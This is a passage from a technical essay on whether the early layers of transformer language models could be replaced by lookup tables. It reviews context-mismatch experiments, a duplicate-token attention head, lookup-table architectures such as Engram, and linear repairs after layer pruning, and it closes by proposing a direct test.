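If the model was Pythia 2.8B, as in the project's main experiments, the whole mismatch after the first layer must come from attention, because Pythia's first MLP gives the same output whether the context is long or short.

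The match varied widely between kinds of token, which the averages do not show. After the first layer, with a context of ten tokens, it was extremely good for tokens made of letters, a group that includes word fragments and all but the most common whole words. It was noticeably worse for 23 very common words, such as "the" and "they", and substantially worse for commas, full stops and line breaks.

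The team offer several guesses about why. The model has to join a fragment to its neighbours before it can do much else with it, but "the" needs no joining, so longer-range processing can start at once. Pronouns may collect information about the person they refer to, and commas may summarize the clause before them. Early full stops and line breaks sometimes act as what the team call resting positions, which have very large vectors, and shortening the passage may turn an ordinary full stop into one. In the Llama and Qwen models where researchers have traced such vectors, they arise only in layers after the first. If the same is true here, this last guess can't explain a mismatch already present in the first layer's output.

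The experiment is partly too lenient as a test of substitutes, because the shortened passage still goes through the real layers. A table of results for every sequence of five tokens could in principle replace them, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 it would need about 3 × 10^23 entries. The experiment is also partly too strict, because the stream from a shortened passage isn't the best possible entry for such a table. The average stream over all longer passages that end in the same five tokens would match at least as closely in squared error. And cosine similarity doesn't show how much the loss would rise, since later layers may ignore the part that doesn't match, or they may need it.

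### A head that finds repeated tokens

The same post mentions a clear exception to local processing, a head in GPT-2 Small's first layer that detects duplicate tokens. This is probably the head that Kamoda's team found, whose weights give the highest scores to earlier copies of the current token. In "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave", such a head can attend from the second "Mary" to the first, eight tokens earlier.

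A table indexed by the current token has only one entry for "Mary", so it can't distinguish the first occurrence from a repeat. A table over the last five tokens can't detect the repetition either, because the first "Mary" is too far back. The first layer of GPT-2 Small performs a computation that neither table can reproduce, so Lad's statement is false for this model in practice as well as in principle.

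Yet this computation is simple, since it only checks whether the current token has occurred before. If a table fails to replace a layer, that shows the layer uses context, but the layer may still be simple. A fair test should also allow short rules that apply to the whole text.

Some evidence suggests that the first layer's attention output is useful well beyond that layer. *First Attentions Last* proposes a transformer in which later MLPs receive this output in place of the attention output from their own layers. It would be surprising if a vector that held only the current token's identity could fill this role, but the proposal concerns the design of new models, not what existing ones compute.

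### Lookup tables built into new models

Several groups have recently trained models that contain large lookup tables. If early layers mostly function as a lookup table, adding a real one should leave them less to compute.

Tseng and De Sa (2026), in *L3*, give each token its own small set of learned vectors and use attention to select among them based on the residual stream. Common tokens such as "then" get up to 512 vectors, while rare ones such as "orm" get one, so the lookup for "orm" doesn't depend on context. Giving every token four vectors instead made the models much worse. This fits the finding that common words depend more on distant context than other words do, though the drop in performance could have other causes.

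Tseng and De Sa added one or two of these lookup layers to Llama-style models without removing any MLPs. In the model with 1.5 billion active parameters, perplexity on WikiText-2 fell from 18.83 to 17.68 with one lookup layer and to 16.72 with two. In a larger model, with lookups after the fourth and sixteenth of 28 layers, the intermediate predictions moved sharply toward the final ones at those two depths. They infer that the tables store results that ordinary layers would otherwise have to recompute. But a lookup placed too early was less useful, because the residual stream didn't yet contain enough context to choose the right vector.

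SCONE, a 2025 design, comes closer to replacing computation. During training, a small transformer produces a vector for each of many short token sequences. Afterward, a table of those vectors replaces the small transformer at the start of the main model. The table gives exactly the same vectors, but only because the small transformer receives only the short sequence as input.

Engram, by Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, looks up the last two and the last three tokens. A full table of such sequences would be far too large, so a hash function assigns each sequence to a row of a smaller table. Different sequences can share a row, and Engram therefore uses eight separate hashes for each length, which makes it unlikely that two sequences collide in all of them. From the vectors it finds, Engram computes a key k and a value v. It then compares the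 key with the current stream h, which has d coordinates, and adds:

output = logistic[ RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(k) / √d ] × v

The logistic function outputs a gate between 0 and 1, which suppresses the value when it doesn't fit the context. A short convolution over neighbouring positions then adjusts the result slightly. The gate tends to open at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

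Cheng and colleagues argue that ordinary models waste early layers on rebuilding phrases such as "Diana, Princess of Wales". They cite a 2024 study in which Ghandeharioun and colleagues decoded a model's representation of "Wales" in that phrase. The representation stood for a country in the United Kingdom in the first two layers, a royal title by the fourth, and Diana herself only by the sixth.

The results partly support the argument. The experiment compared two mixture-of-experts models with 30 layers and the same total number of parameters. One had 17 fewer experts per layer and an Engram table instead. At the last token of people's names and similar phrases, the Engram model's fifth layer was most similar to roughly the twelfth layer of the ordinary model. The Engram model also scored higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge (60.4 against 57.4 per cent), and on BBH, a set of reasoning tests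 (55.9 against 50.9).

But both models kept all 30 layers, so the comparison doesn't show that a table can replace any of them. The resemblance also comes from the tokens where a table of phrases should help most. The table instead replaced capacity spread across the whole network. In smaller models, Cheng and colleagues moved parameters from unused experts to the table. The loss was lowest when they moved 20 to 25 per cent, and at about 60 per cent it was still close to that of a model with no table. They say that beyond that point a table can't make up for the lost computation.

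A single table at the second layer lowered a 12-layer model's loss from 1.808 to 1.770, while one at the first layer helped less. This is also evidence against replacing the first layer with a table. Cheng and colleagues explain that the gate needs at least one round of attention before it can detect whether a phrase fits.

When the researchers switched the table off in a trained model, it kept 29 to 44 per cent of its scores on factual tests but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. They acknowledge that the model never ran without the table in training, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar inputs, as with any deletion. A model trained with a table may also divide its work differently from one trained without one.

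Engram is now used outside experimental models. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram tables at its second and fifteenth layers. *NGM* (2026) describes a method that builds vectors for short token sequences from an already trained model's own embeddings, with no further training. Like Engram, it adds to the existing layers without removing any.

### Linear repairs after deletion

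Pruning researchers have tested linear substitutes directly on trained models, though mostly for deep layers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PCC*, delete layers and then correct the stream at the gap. They pick the 0.5 per cent of coordinates that change most across the missing layers, about 20 of 4,096 in Llama 2 7B, and fit a straight line for each:

new value = a × old value + b

The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 after a block of 7 layers (10 in Llama 2 13B) was removed from the deeper part of each model. The last column gives the share recovered, calculated by applying the formula to the logarithms of these perplexities.

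| Model | Intact | After deletion | After linear repair | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, block chosen by ShortGPT | 6.13 | 57.77 | 27.74 | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B, block chosen by LLM-Streamline | 6.13 | 2,305.17 | 64.82 | 60% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 18.45 | 14.50 | 20% |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.88 | 9.77 | 8.69 | 17% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 6.03 | 103.59 | 21.21 | 56% |

The repair helped most where deletion had done the most damage. It uses only a few dozen numbers, too few to reproduce what seven layers compute, so much of the damage in those cases must have come from a few coordinates being at the wrong scale or offset. This supports the view that the damage from deletion is partly a measure of broken signals. LinearPatch, an existing method that rescales all the coordinates, did about as well overall.

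When Wang and colleagues deleted scattered layers, the initial damage was smaller, and the repair recovered only 5 to 7 per cent of it. They then copied the intact model's exact values into the chosen coordinates, which is the best any repair of those coordinates could do at that gap. This recovered only 6 to 11 per cent of the damage, by the same formula, in the three models they tested. Most of what the scattered layers contribute must therefore lie in the other coordinates.

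Wang and colleagues justify the straight lines by showing that the old and new values are strongly correlated, often above 0.95. But a coordinate's new value includes its old one, so the two can be highly correlated even if the layer's own contribution isn't linear. The share recovered avoids this problem because its baseline, plain deletion, already keeps the old value.

Wang and colleagues provide limited evidence of how recovery varies with depth in one of their models, Llama 2 13B. They deleted scattered layers, including one labelled 2, probably the third, and reported perplexity as they repaired successive gaps, apparently adding each repair to the ones before. Perplexity fell from 8.17 to 8.01 after they repaired the early gap, to 7.92 after the gap at layers 12 to 14, and to 7.91 after the four later gaps. Repairing the early gap thus produced about 60 per cent of the improvement.

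That may mean early layers are easier to approximate with a linear map, or just that deleting this one did more damage or that the first repair is credited with the most improvement. In Llama 2 7B, where all the deleted layers were later in the network, the largest improvement came from repairing a gap about three quarters of the way through. Without knowing the damage from each deletion separately, we can't calculate what share of it was recovered at each depth.

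Retraining is a more powerful repair than substituting a linear map. LLM-Streamline, by Wang and colleagues, trains one small layer to reproduce what a removed block did to the residual stream. The blocks removed in their comparison were all deep, and Gromov's team also retrained models mainly after removing deep layers, so neither result shows whether retraining could make up for a missing first layer. Even if it could, that wouldn't show that the first layer's work was simple, because the second layer might have learned to do the same complicated work.

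### A direct test

None of these experiments puts a table in place of a trained model's first layer and measures the loss. McDougall's team did use such a table in GPT-2 Small, but only to identify tokens to a single late head. A test of the whole layer could run as follows:

1. Run an intact model on a large collection of text and record what the first layer adds to the stream at every token.
2. Average these vectors separately for each token in the vocabulary. Among all tables indexed by the current token, this one has the smallest squared error.
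3. Delete the first layer, add the table's entry for each token instead, and measure the loss on new text.
4. Do the same with the best constant, with a linear map fitted to the embedding, and with a table of frequent two- and three-token sequences that falls back on the single-token entry for the rest.
5. Also try the layer's real output on a shortened context, to find out how much any substitute limited to nearby tokens could recover.
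6. Repeat all this with the first two layers replaced together, then the first three, and so on, and with single layers from the middle of the network for comparison.

The first position in each text needs its own entries, because the layer's output for a token there may differ greatly from its average for the same token elsewhere, and later layers may rely on that output for an attention sink. For middle layers, the loss would be more informative than the share recovered, because deleting one often raises the loss so little that the share's denominator would be almost zero.

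Each account of the early layers predicts a different result. If the damage comes from a missing fixed signal, the constant should undo most of it. If the first layer is an extended embedding, the constant should fail and the single-token table should do nearly as well as the real layer. If the layer joins word fragments, the table of short sequences should do clearly better than the single-token table, mainly on words the tokenizer splits.

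The test should ideally use two models, one that runs attention and the MLP in parallel, such as Pythia, and one that runs them in sequence, such as Llama. In Pythia, researchers could keep the first MLP, since a table reproduces it exactly, and replace only attention. They should also report the loss separately for repeated names, split words and punctuation, because a table that worked on most tokens could still fail on all three.
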